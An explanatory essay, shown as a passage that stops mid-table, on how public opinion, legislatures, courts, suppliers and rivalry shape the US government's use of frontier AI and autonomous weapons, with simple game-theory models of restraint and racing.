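# Public Opinion and the Governance of Frontier AI in National Security

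## Frontier AI in military and intelligence work, and who decides on its use

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, write software, defend computer networks and pick out targets. Since 2025 the United States has bought some of the most capable systems for this work from the same companies that sell chatbots to the public. Public opinion researchers study what citizens think of these uses and whether their opinions influence the officials, legislators and executives who decide on them. People say in polls that they are uneasy about AI and also afraid of falling behind rival countries. How officials respond to these views is harder to trace, because many decisions happen inside agencies that keep their work secret.

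### Frontier models, and why armed forces buy them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build most of them. The same model can summarise a cable, translate an intercept, write code and look for security holes in a network. The frontier moves whenever a better model comes out, and no fixed definition covers all purposes. The US government has defined it for one purpose only. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. A model could therefore lead the field in planning or translation and still not qualify.

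Military AI means any AI-enabled system that armed forces use, from logistics and image analysis to weapons. Much of it does not use frontier models. A missile that recognises the outline of a ship, for example, runs on narrow software, and armed forces had such missiles well before chatbots.

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) buys its AI, although governments could in principle build it in their own laboratories, as they did the atomic bomb. One reason is that the leading developer changes often. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that relying on a single supplier had been a mistake, since that supplier might have fallen behind. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes his explanation that "every month this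 industry changes — maybe every week". A ministry that trained its own model would have to keep up that pace with only one customer to pay for it. Another reason is that the Pentagon can run models on secure cloud systems that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle already operate, instead of building from nothing, as TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explains. A department instruction in force since 8 September 2026 also tells Pentagon offices to look to existing, open-source and commercial software before they develop anything new, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

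In July 2025 the Pentagon signed up Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). On 1 May 2026 it announced deals with seven suppliers to run commercial AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). By then more than 1.3 million defence personnel had used the department's own five-month-old AI platform, GenAI.mil (The Straits Times, 2026, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies*). It is less clear how much this helps them. One official told Vincent that a job that takes four hours on government systems takes twenty minutes at home with a paid subscription to Claude, Anthropic's model.

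A purchase of this kind settles very little about use. The model that tidies a memo can also rank targets.

### From office work to weapons

Two scales help to sort the uses: how close a use comes to killing someone, and how much the machine decides. They often diverge.

Office work is a low-risk use of frontier AI. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that subordinates must run any written product through AI at least once before bringing it in. A person still reads the result, and a bad draft wastes time. Software is riskier because the code may end up in a weapon or a flight system. The September instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified input, and MeriTalk reports that any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions needs human review and approval.

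Cyber work is harder to classify. The June executive order directs agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, access cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A model that scans a hospital's software for flaws protects patients, but an attacker can use the same skill. What the model may do after it finds a flaw depends on the permissions its operators give it.

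The military also uses frontier AI for intelligence and planning. The Pentagon says the models on its classified networks will combine data, improve commanders' picture of events and "augment" their decisions. This is decision support, in which AI analyses or recommends and a human decides. Some of it is far from violence, such as condensing a thousand pages of foreign broadcasts, and some is very close to it. Much of the classified work done with Anthropic's models ran through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform US forces use in targeting, and TechSpot reports that the military used those models during the 2026 war with Iran. Formally, a human makes the decisions in such a system, but the amount of human scrutiny can vary widely. An analyst counts as the human who decides whether they approve a suggested target in seconds or go back to the original images first.

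With weapons themselves the vocabulary gets stricter. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the three arrangements that the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, distinguishes:

- *Human in the loop*: a person must approve an action before the system takes it. For a weapon, this means that an operator has selected the target or the specific group of targets. A "fire and forget" missile qualifies, because it steers itself but only towards something a person chose.
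- *Human on the loop*: the weapon selects and attacks while an operator watches and can stop it. Shipboard guns that shoot down incoming missiles can work this way. They have been in service since the 1970s, and they act too fast for anyone to approve each shot.
- *Human out of the loop*: once activated, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. This is a lethal autonomous weapon.

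The two scales diverge for the shipboard gun, which decides nearly everything but usually destroys another machine. Confirmed examples of lethal autonomous weapons are hard to find. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that a Kargu-2 drone had attacked people in Libya the year before, possibly with no human directing it, and similar claims have since come from the war in Ukraine. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cautions that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in a given attack. US officials have not said publicly whether they have developed such weapons.

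Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that an autonomous weapon differs from a decision-support tool because it selects targets without human intervention, and that diplomats have given strikingly little attention to what "select" means. An expert group at the United Nations tried to define part of the term in September 2026. Humans select the target if they pick out a particular enemy formation for the weapon to attack, but the machine selects it if they give the weapon a category of target and it works out which nearby objects belong to that category.

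None of these definitions depends on how advanced the software is. An autonomous weapon need not contain AI, and plenty of military drones are under full human control. The debates over "killer robots" and frontier AI therefore overlap less than a reader of headlines might think. A complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons would not affect Maven, because people decide whether to act on its recommendations. Anyone reading a poll on military AI needs to know which of these things the respondents had in mind.

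### Who can set limits

In the United States, the executive branch moves first and fastest. The president can issue an order, and the defence secretary can issue a directive, an instruction or a memo, without a vote. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that on 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used a speech and a memo to start work on an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he does not expect to exist for another year. The executive can undo its own limits just as easily. US policy requires extra review of lethal autonomous weapons but does not forbid them, contrary to a common belief, and the defence department can rewrite that policy itself.

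The department also sets limits on use, or declines to, in its contracts. The May 2026 agreements cover "lawful operational use", and Google's reportedly covers "any lawful government purpose", according to The Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*. Under such terms, called "all lawful uses" here, the company adds no limits beyond the law, so the contract permits any use that no statute forbids. The public seldom sees the wording. The Intercept, an American news site, had to sue for the records behind its report *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

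Congress can make a use of AI illegal, which no contract can do. It can also refuse to fund a programme and question officials in hearings. On autonomous weapons, it has mostly required reports. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy, to require the Pentagon to report changes to its autonomy directive within 30 days, notify Congress of any waiver, and file an annual report until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements give legislators information about what the department has done, but no veto over it.

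The definition in a Senate bill, S. 4697, covers a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention, according to the text at govinfo. The draft text in the UN talks says "identify, select, and engage". Because the bill uses "or", it would cover a weapon that does any one of those things by itself, which would include a lot of existing hardware.

A treaty could bind both the president and Congress, but none exists. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a November 2026 conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but its legal force is still undecided. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate such an instrument. In the meantime, the general law of armed conflict applies, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

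Courts act only when someone brings a case, and in security cases they tend to defer to the government. When Anthropic sued over its exclusion from defence work, a federal appeals court held in September 2026 that it should read an ambiguous procurement law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) compares that ruling with an August decision in which a lower court ruled against the Department of War under a different statute. Judges can therefore rule against the department, but the outcome depends a great deal on which law it used.

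A supplier can influence how its AI is used through its terms of use or by refusing to sell. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the programme behind today's targeting platform, after its employees protested. By 2026 Google was on the list for classified work. TechSpot reports that several of the companies with 2026 agreements have said their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Such public statements bind the Pentagon only if the contract repeats them. The Pentagon can also punish a supplier that refuses its terms by designating it a supply-chain risk, a finding that the supplier endangers national security. This designation, which Anthropic received in March 2026, bars a company from some or all defence work.

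At a Senate hearing on 30 April 2026, Hegseth argued against letting suppliers limit how the military uses their products. Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* quotes him as saying that Anthropic's conditions were like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at". The argument has some merit, since neither company is elected. But Boeing designs a bomber for a specific purpose, while a general-purpose model can be used for tasks its maker never tested it on, and the maker may know better than the buyer where it fails.

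Voters influence military AI only indirectly, through the officials and companies that make the decisions. The United States has no national referendum, so Americans cannot vote on a particular weapon or contract. They elect a president every four years, and the House of Representatives and a third of the Senate every two, but in each election military AI is one issue among many, including prices and immigration. They can also write to legislators, join campaigns, and buy from one AI company instead of another.

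In parliamentary systems such as Britain's and Germany's, by contrast, the government stays in office only while a majority in parliament supports it, so the same parties usually control both the defence ministry and the legislature. Open fights between the two are rarer, and pressure tends to go through the governing party's own members or a coalition partner. Germany's government needs parliament's consent to send armed forces into combat abroad, but no British statute requires such consent.

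### Two kinds of rules, and three questions about the public

"Governance" here covers two kinds of rules. The first governs how military and intelligence agencies may use AI, such as whether a model may help choose targets or whether a weapon may fire on its own. The second governs AI developers on security grounds. The June executive order belongs mostly to the second kind. It offers companies a voluntary arrangement in which the government gets access to a covered frontier model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do, and under its terms it may not be read as creating a compulsory licence. Both kinds of rules involve the NSA, which has its own intelligence uses for such models and also decides which models the order covers.

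A citizen can easily want strict rules on the release of AI models and loose rules on their military use, or the reverse. Someone who fears China may want the Pentagon to have every model available and the government to inspect those models before anyone else gets them. Poll questions about "regulating AI" don't distinguish between the two kinds of rules.

People who ask whether the public can restrain military AI tend to conflate three questions: what people prefer, how much they care, and whether anyone with power responds. Suppose seven in ten adults in a country tell a pollster that they oppose lethal autonomous weapons, but only two in a hundred mention military AI when asked what will decide their vote. The issue has low salience, meaning that it carries little weight when people vote or act, whichever side they take. A defence minister could buy the weapons and lose almost no votes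 over it at the next election. Political scientists call this a permissive consensus, in which the public either accepts a policy or cares too little about it to constrain leaders' choices.

Response is the hardest of the three to observe. Public surveys measure preference directly and salience somewhat less well, but they cannot show why a minister acted. If the parliament of that invented country did ban the weapons, it might have done so because voters objected, because a general advised that the weapons were unreliable, or because they were too expensive.

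## How public opinion can reach security policy

If voters did cause the ban in that hypothetical country, something must connect their opinions to the vote in parliament. Political scientists have worked out several possible mechanisms. These can encourage a government to act as well as restrain it, since a minister who expects voters to approve of a new weapon has one more reason to buy it.

### Routes of influence

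Public opinion can reach security policy most directly through elections. Candidates take different positions on a military question, enough voters notice and choose on that basis to change who wins, and the winner keeps the promise. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) call this selection in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*. Foreign policy matters more in elections than is often assumed. Holsti (1992), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Policy*, a review of mostly American research, cites a study that found it had large effects in five of the nine presidential campaigns from 1952 to 1984. But selection fails when the candidates agree or nobody asks for their positions, and both are easy to imagine with military AI. Voters could also remove a president over a war without ever forming a view of the software used to pick its targets.

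Leaders may also change course before anyone votes. They guess how voters would react to a policy and whether voters would hear of it and remember it on polling day, and they drop it if the likely electoral damage is too great. Tomz and colleagues call this responsiveness, and the Israeli legislators they studied expected serious political damage if they defied the public on the use of force. Holsti gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Transcripts of a White House meeting suggest that President Kennedy was ready to trade American missiles in Turkey for Soviet ones in Cuba, largely because he would have struggled to explain to the public why he had turned down a deal that looked so fair.

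Anticipating voters' reactions does not restrain a leader who expects them never to find out, or who expects the political consequences to come late. In the summer of 1965 George Ball, a senior State Department official, showed a White House meeting a chart that compared public opinion with American casualties in Korea. He predicted that the public would not support a long and inconclusive war in Vietnam, but President Johnson escalated the war.

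People press legislators through letters, calls, donations and threats to vote for someone else. If enough of this pressure comes from a legislator's own district, she may push for hearings, withhold money or back a law, and the executive then has to comply. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Holsti cites a 1963 study by Miller and Stokes, who found that constituents' views influenced House members less on foreign policy than on domestic matters, though a later study found a strong effect on votes over Pentagon spending in 1981. Officials also use legislators to gauge public opinion. Philip Powlick interviewed officials about the American intervention in Lebanon in the early 1980s and found that they tended to treat the mood of Congress as the mood of the public.

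This route breaks when Congress has nothing to vote on, as with the Pentagon's AI contracts and its autonomy directive.

Because the Pentagon buys frontier AI from firms that also sell to the public, customers and staff have influence that they never had over missile makers. When people learn of a contract, some cancel their subscriptions or refuse to work on it. If the company decides that losing them would hurt it more than losing the government's business, it insists on a limit or withdraws. Pressure from Google's staff had this effect in 2018, over Project Maven. But a limit lasts only if the government needs that particular company. With seven suppliers on its classified networks, the Pentagon can usually turn to another, and it can punish the one that refused. Staff are also unelected and unrepresentative of the public, yet a few hundred engineers who are hard to replace may influence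 an AI company more than a million users on the free plan.

Moral objections can become law without deciding any election. Campaigners name and define an act that many people think is wrong, recruit sympathetic governments, and press for a treaty or statute that binds even officials who don't share the objection. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, identify this as the way opinion could restrict military AI. Campaigners against lethal autonomous weapons have an advantage because fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in all nine countries surveyed, but they can still fail if the governments that build the weapons refuse to sign a treaty. Some of the opposition may also be conditional. Jungherr and colleagues cite research by Horowitz and Maxey in which some people objected on principle to taking humans out of life-and-death decisions, while others'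 objections depended on how effective they expected the weapons to be, so a successful demonstration could win over the second group.

### The case that opinion follows leaders

In the two decades or so after 1945, most American scholars came to think that public opinion on foreign affairs was volatile, incoherent and, in the end, had little effect. Holsti calls this view the Almond-Lippmann consensus, after the political scientist Gabriel Almond and the journalist Walter Lippmann. One State Department official, whom the researcher Bernard Cohen quoted in 1973, was blunt about the last point: "To hell with public opinion.... We should lead, and not follow."

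Later work has weakened the claim that public opinion swings wildly. The sceptics' better argument today is that people may hold fairly steady views on security but get them from the leaders those views should restrain.

Elite-cue theory, which comes largely from John Zaller's 1992 work, holds that people form their views from elite cues, which are signals from politicians, officers or experts. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on attitudes to immigration, summarises Zaller's view as being that elites in government and the media shape the public's political views. For example, someone who has never thought about AI in targeting might hear a trusted senator or general call it safe and adopt that opinion with little effort.

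The press can strengthen the effect. Baum and Potter (2015), in *Looking for Democratic Constraint*, describe the prevailing view among researchers that American media match their foreign coverage to the range of opinion among politicians. When both parties back a president, the coverage shows little disagreement and the public tends to go along, but when the parties fight, the public divides along party lines.

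In *Assuming the costs of war*, Adam Berinsky (2007) applied the idea to surveys from the Second World War and the Iraq war. He found little evidence that citizens make complicated calculations of a war's costs and benefits. The pattern of conflict among politicians mattered more. John Mueller had reached a different conclusion about Korea and Vietnam. In Holsti's account, opposition to those wars rose with battle deaths, as though people were applying a crude but sensible rule. The two explanations are hard to separate, because mounting deaths also give politicians a reason to turn against a war.

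Cues work best on complex issues and among people who know little or are not much involved, according to research cited in *Who Gets to Come In?* Military AI meets both conditions for most people. *What Moves Public Opinion?* (Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, 1987) compared network television news with shifts in Americans' policy preferences and found that commentators, experts and popular presidents moved opinion their way. Unpopular presidents did not, and interest groups tended to move opinion in the opposite direction, which is a risk for anyone planning a campaign. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) found that senior officers can also shift attitudes slightly. If the theory is right, majority opposition to autonomous weapons may disappear once a popular president and a few generals argue for them.

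Where a permissive consensus already exists, a leader may not have to persuade anyone. Jungherr and colleagues take the term "permissive consensus" from work by Hooghe and Marks and from a book Holsti wrote after his 1992 review. The review itself includes a similar phrase, from William Caspary's 1970 finding of a "strong and stable permissive mood" among Americans towards an active role abroad. Jungherr and colleagues call opinion on military AI "conditionally permissive" because the unease is concentrated on fully autonomous lethal force. Officials who avoided that use would then be fairly free to use AI for logistics, cyber work and decision support, possibly including systems that recommend targets.

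Secrecy is a more basic obstacle. Voters cannot punish a decision they never hear of, and customers cannot boycott a company over an unannounced contract. Baum and Potter (2013), in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, argue that the threat of punishment at home works only if citizens can learn about failures abroad. AI adds a further difficulty, because even when everyone knows that a strike killed civilians, outsiders may be unable to tell whether software picked the target. Secrecy weakens anticipation less than it weakens the other routes, provided that officials fear a leak.

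### When opinion can bind

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro answered the older sceptics with data from more than 6,000 questions that the major American pollsters had asked since the 1930s, almost a fifth of them at least twice. Using a six-point difference as the cutoff for change, they found a good deal of stability, on foreign policy as much as on domestic policy. A war, crisis or other event usually explained the abrupt shifts.

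In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) examined 357 significant shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. By Holsti's account of the figures, policy changed afterwards in 231 cases, and in 153 of those (66%) it moved in the same direction as opinion. The share was 62% for foreign policy and 70% for domestic policy. Policy that moved at random would match opinion about half the time, so these rates are respectable but not overwhelming. If cases with no clear policy change are included, policy moved in the direction of opinion after 43% of the shifts. Page and Shapiro found the closest match for large, stable shifts on salient issues. They concluded that opinion is often a proximate cause of policy, but warned against inferring too much democratic responsiveness from this.

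A closer match between policy and public opinion is not always better for democracy. Another study in Holsti's review found that foreign policy agreed with public preferences in 92% of cases from 1960 to 1974. Its author suggested, as one explanation, that leaders can manipulate opinion especially easily on foreign affairs.

Leaders heed the public in some democracies and ignore it in others. Four days before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, 54% of the British public thought a war unjustified and 30% thought it justified, but Tony Blair committed 45,000 troops. Canada and France stayed out, and both cited opposition at home. Baum and Potter attribute the difference to information. They argue that leaders have strong reasons to hide their mistakes, so someone with standing has to expose them and citizens have to hear about it. This requires both opposition parties, which are the most reliable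 source of such exposure, and accessible news media, which carry it to voters.

They tested this on pairs of countries from 1965 to 2006 and found that states with several parties and wide access to the media were less prone to start military conflicts. For the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, wider media access was associated with more public opposition and fewer troops in countries with many parties, but with less opposition and more troops in countries with few. Without strong opposition parties, news coverage may simply have carried the government's case to more people.

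The number of parties is a rough measure, as Baum and Potter admit, and starting a war is far more visible than buying software. Still, their theory implies that the public constrains leaders less in the United States, where only two parties matter, than in multiparty democracies with similarly wide access to news. Baum and Potter say that dissidents and groups such as Human Rights Watch can sometimes alert the public when opposition parties don't. An AI supplier in a public dispute with the Pentagon could presumably do so too.

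Voters can form opinions on military AI without understanding the technology. Holsti describes research by Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley in which people derived their views on defence spending or nuclear arms from a few general attitudes, such as how they felt about militarism and the morality of war. Someone who doesn't know how a targeting platform works can still react coherently to the news that operators approve its suggestions in seconds, but only if someone reports it.

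Berinsky's theory and Baum and Potter's are closer than they seem, because both give reason to expect a quiet public whenever politicians agree. If Republicans and Democrats both support a military use of AI, neither theory predicts much public pressure to stop it, whatever polls show.

### Majorities that lose

After the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, around 90% of Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers, but the measure failed in the Senate. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2013), in *The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation*, attribute this to voters caring about some issues much more than others and having only one vote to hold a politician to account. Hill (2022) studies the same episode and suggests how politicians could tell who cared. The minority who opposed new rules appear to have taken political action that required more effort than people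 with a mild preference would make.

In a hypothetical example, a legislator represents 100,000 voters and must decide whether to back a limit on military AI. Of these voters, 70% support the limit and 20% oppose it, but only 2% will choose a candidate because they support it, compared with 10% who will do so because they oppose it. Everyone else votes on other issues.

If she backs the limit, then among the people who vote on this issue she gets 2,000 votes and her opponent gets 10,000:

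2,000 − 10,000 = −8,000

A candidate who supports the limit starts 8,000 votes behind, or 8% of the electorate. If she opposes it, she starts 8,000 votes ahead, even though the public favors the limit by 70% to 20%. One in seven supporters of the limit would have to base their vote on the issue to close this gap, and only one in 35 does at present.

The sum is right only if all these voters are open to persuasion, and often they are not. Suppose that nine in ten of the intense opponents would vote for the other party whatever the legislator did. Then her choice could sway only 1,000 of them, compared with 2,000 intense supporters, so backing the limit would leave her 1,000 ahead among the voters she can influence. A legislator therefore needs to know which voters might switch, as well as how strongly they feel.

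The timing of a vote also matters. In *Guns, Environment, and Abortion*, Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2018) built a model in which politicians vote as they please early in a term and move towards single-issue minorities as re-election approaches. They found that pattern in the votes of US senators, who serve six-year terms. A majority that wants a limit on military AI might therefore have a better chance of getting it soon after an election than just before one, if the senators agree with that majority.

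Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed five countries in June 2025 and found that people ranked AI in general below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. They argue that elites and institutions mostly settle policy when the public is not paying attention. They want more public pressure for AI rules and recommend mobilising people over jobs and children, the themes that did best in their message tests. That could make AI an election issue without making military AI one, since legislators could not infer parents' views on military targeting from their objections to children's chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also point to new super PACs, American political committees that can spend without limit on elections. These aim to elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI, so the minority with intense views on this issue may include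 well-funded opponents of regulation.

### Telling constraint from coincidence

When a government adopts a limit that most people want, public opinion may not be the cause. Leaders may have been responding to a foreign power, or may have persuaded the public to support the limit beforehand.

One way to check whether leaders shaped public opinion is to see whether opinion or policy changed first. If opinion changed first, leaders probably did not create the change by defending a decision they had already made, although Holsti notes that they could have staged the event that caused it. Applying this check to AI requires polls that ask the same question year after year. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of opinion on AI in the United States. Their database held about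 1,800 questions from 218 studies, but pollsters word their questions so differently that the answers are hard to compare.

Internal records can show what officials thought they were responding to. Robert Hilderbrand studied American presidents from 1897 to 1921 and found that public opinion entered their discussions only after they had decided. If a memo shows officials dropping an option because voters would not accept it, that is evidence that public opinion constrained them, while a memo about how to win support for a decision is evidence that it did not. Neither kind of memo is conclusive, because officials sometimes mention the public to look good on the record and sometimes leave it out because they take its influence for granted.

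Giving up a weapon that the generals had asked for is much stronger evidence of public influence than promising not to deploy one they already distrust. Influence is hardest to establish when the government did not act. Most Americans opposed military involvement in Central America in the 1980s, and the Reagan administration did not invade Nicaragua, but Holsti sees no easy way of knowing whether it would otherwise have done so. A dated plan that officials drew up and then abandoned would help settle such cases.

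Either voters or the general's warning about unreliable weapons could explain the ban in the invented country, and comparing legislators can help tell which did. If voters caused the ban, members in close seats or near an election should have moved towards it more than members in safe seats. If the warning caused it, the safety of a member's seat should have made little difference.

Thomas Graham studied four American arms control decisions, using more than 500 surveys and primary documents, and concluded that public opinion had an important effect at every stage from agenda setting to implementation. The effect varied with the size of the majority, depending on whether support was 50–59%, 60–69%, 70–79% or above 80%, a pattern unlikely to be a coincidence. Graham had polls and documents from Truman's presidency through Reagan's, while the evidence on the AI contracts of 2026 is limited to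 a few years of polls and very few primary documents.

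## How fear of a rival changes what a public will accept

People judge a military policy partly by what other countries are doing, which the examples so far left out. Someone who dislikes autonomous weapons may still not want her country to be the only one without them, so her support for a limit depends partly on what she expects a rival to do.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that states usually face this problem but householders rarely do, since bars on the windows alarm only burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid a rival's coast and cut off its colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary,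 Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because Germany did aim its fleet at Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own navy threatened German trade and colonies.

Frontier AI fits this pattern, at least in cyber work, because a rival cannot easily tell from outside whether a model that looks for software flaws is being used to protect hospitals or to prepare an attack on the rival's power grid.

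Leaders who don't understand the security dilemma make it worse. If they assume that a rival knows their arms are defensive, they take its objections as proof of aggression. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a nation planning an attack had reason to fear the treaty. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake by treating Hitler as though he had limited and legitimate grievances, with disastrous results.

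Fear can also narrow the options that officials consider. In 1903 a British army memo compared what would happen near the border of Persia and Afghanistan if Britain built a railway, if Russia did, or if both did. It favoured building because a Russian railway alone would leave Britain much worse off, whereas if both built, Britain would have wasted money but would otherwise be no worse off. Jervis notes that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

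### A small game with the public in it

The game below includes that fourth outcome. The game and its numbers are invented for illustration. Two states choose at the same time whether to restrain or race, for example by limiting or rushing an AI system that picks targets, and they cannot make a binding agreement. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
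|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −1 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A government that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of −1 if its rival also races. So both governments race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The public adds two penalties to the model. The first, *p*, is the penalty a public imposes on its own government for racing, such as lost votes or boycotts of the government's suppliers. The second, *q*, is the penalty it imposes if the government holds back and the country falls behind. The same person can contribute to both.

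| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −1 − *q* |
| Race | 4 − *p* | 1 − *p* |

If the rival restrains, a government does better by restraining too when *p* is above 1, because 3 is then more than 4 − *p*. If the rival races, the government does better by restraining only when *p* is above 2 + *q*, because −1 − *q* is then more than 1 − *p*.

The fear of falling behind, *q*, appears only in the second condition, so a public that is very afraid of a rival can still want a limit that the rival also keeps. If a poll question proposes a limit without specifying what the rival will do, respondents have to guess, and two people with the same values may answer differently because their guesses differ.

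Suppose only one country's public objects to racing. The rival government faces no penalty, so it races. If *p* in the first country is below 2 + *q*, its government also races, and the public's objection makes it unpopular without changing its policy. If *p* is above 2 + *q*, it alone shows restraint and gets a payoff of −1 − *q*, while the rival gets 4.

The result can be better if both publics object. When *p* is between 1 and 2 + *q* in both countries, each government wants to restrain if the other restrains and race if the other races. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither government gains by abandoning it, but mutual racing is stable too. The game becomes what Jervis, following Rousseau, calls a Stag Hunt. All the hunters would rather trap a stag together than chase rabbits, but a hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit has reason to do the same.

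How much trust mutual restraint requires follows from the payoffs. Let *r* be the probability, in one government's judgement, that the other will restrain. The expected payoffs are:

Restrain: 3*r* − (1 + *q*)(1 − *r*)

Race: (4 − *p*)*r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) = 1 − *p* + 3*r*

Restraining is better when (1 + *q*)*r* is more than 2 + *q* − *p*. The government therefore needs *r* to be above

*r*\* = (2 + *q* − *p*) / (1 + *q*)

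With *p* at 1.5 and no fear of falling behind (*q* = 0), the government will act on the public's objection to racing only if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to restrain itself. If *q* rises to 1, that threshold rises to 75%, even though the public objects to racing as strongly as before. *p* would have to rise to 2 to bring the threshold back down to 50%.

Jervis's account broadly supports these two effects. He thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly, and that the dilemma weakens when pressing concerns at home mean a government gives up more by arming. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was partly about the size of the loss in the table's top right corner. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, while supporters expected a catastrophe if it did.

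Governments can also try to change *r* directly. Jervis suggests breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct and loses little if the other cheats. The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could be a start, though they would have to agree on something small enough to check.

The game's biggest simplification is treating *p* and *q* as fixed. If people take their views on security from leaders, as elite-cue theory holds, a president who wants to race can raise *q* by talking about the rival's progress.

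### Negotiating in front of a sceptical legislature

Unlike the governments in the game, real governments can sign a treaty, but they then have to get it accepted at home. Putnam (1988) describes treaty negotiations as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with a foreign government and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. He defines a country's "win-set" as the agreements that a majority at home would accept. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

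Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating over how many inspections of AI facilities the United States may carry out in China each year. Beijing will accept up to 10, and the US Senate will ratify a treaty only if it allows at least 4, so the two sides could agree on any number from 4 to 10. If the Senate becomes more suspicious and insists on 8, the range shrinks to 8–10, which suits Washington, but if it insists on 12, there is no treaty.

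A sceptical legislature can therefore strengthen a negotiator's bargaining position. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. But the same scepticism gives the other side a reason to doubt American promises. Putnam distinguishes a government that chooses to break its word from one that cannot keep it because ratification fails. He calls the second case "involuntary defection". In one of his examples, US trade negotiators agreed to change American customs rules, but Congress failed to ratify the change. In the game, a Chinese government that expects ratification to fail has a lower *r*, however sincere it thinks the president is.

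Public pressure can help a treaty win ratification. Putnam argues that the win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, grows when people think they would be worse off without an agreement. A public that strongly dislikes an AI race would therefore accept more of the possible treaties. But Putnam also observes that in arms talks, people at home seldom complain that a deal cuts the opponent's arms too much. The opposition comes mostly from hawks, so a divided public makes ratification less likely.

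Putnam developed the theory mainly from a 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where the governments worried about whether President Carter could deliver on energy policy. A broken promise on weapons does more harm than one on oil prices, so governments negotiating over military AI would probably worry about deliberate cheating as well. Because the executive can undo many American limits alone, Beijing would also have to trust the next president, whose actions the current one cannot guarantee.

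### When more information makes things worse

Governments can build trust by learning about each other, but some kinds of knowledge make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between the teams ranges from 0, when they don't care who succeeds, to 1, when they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

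Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

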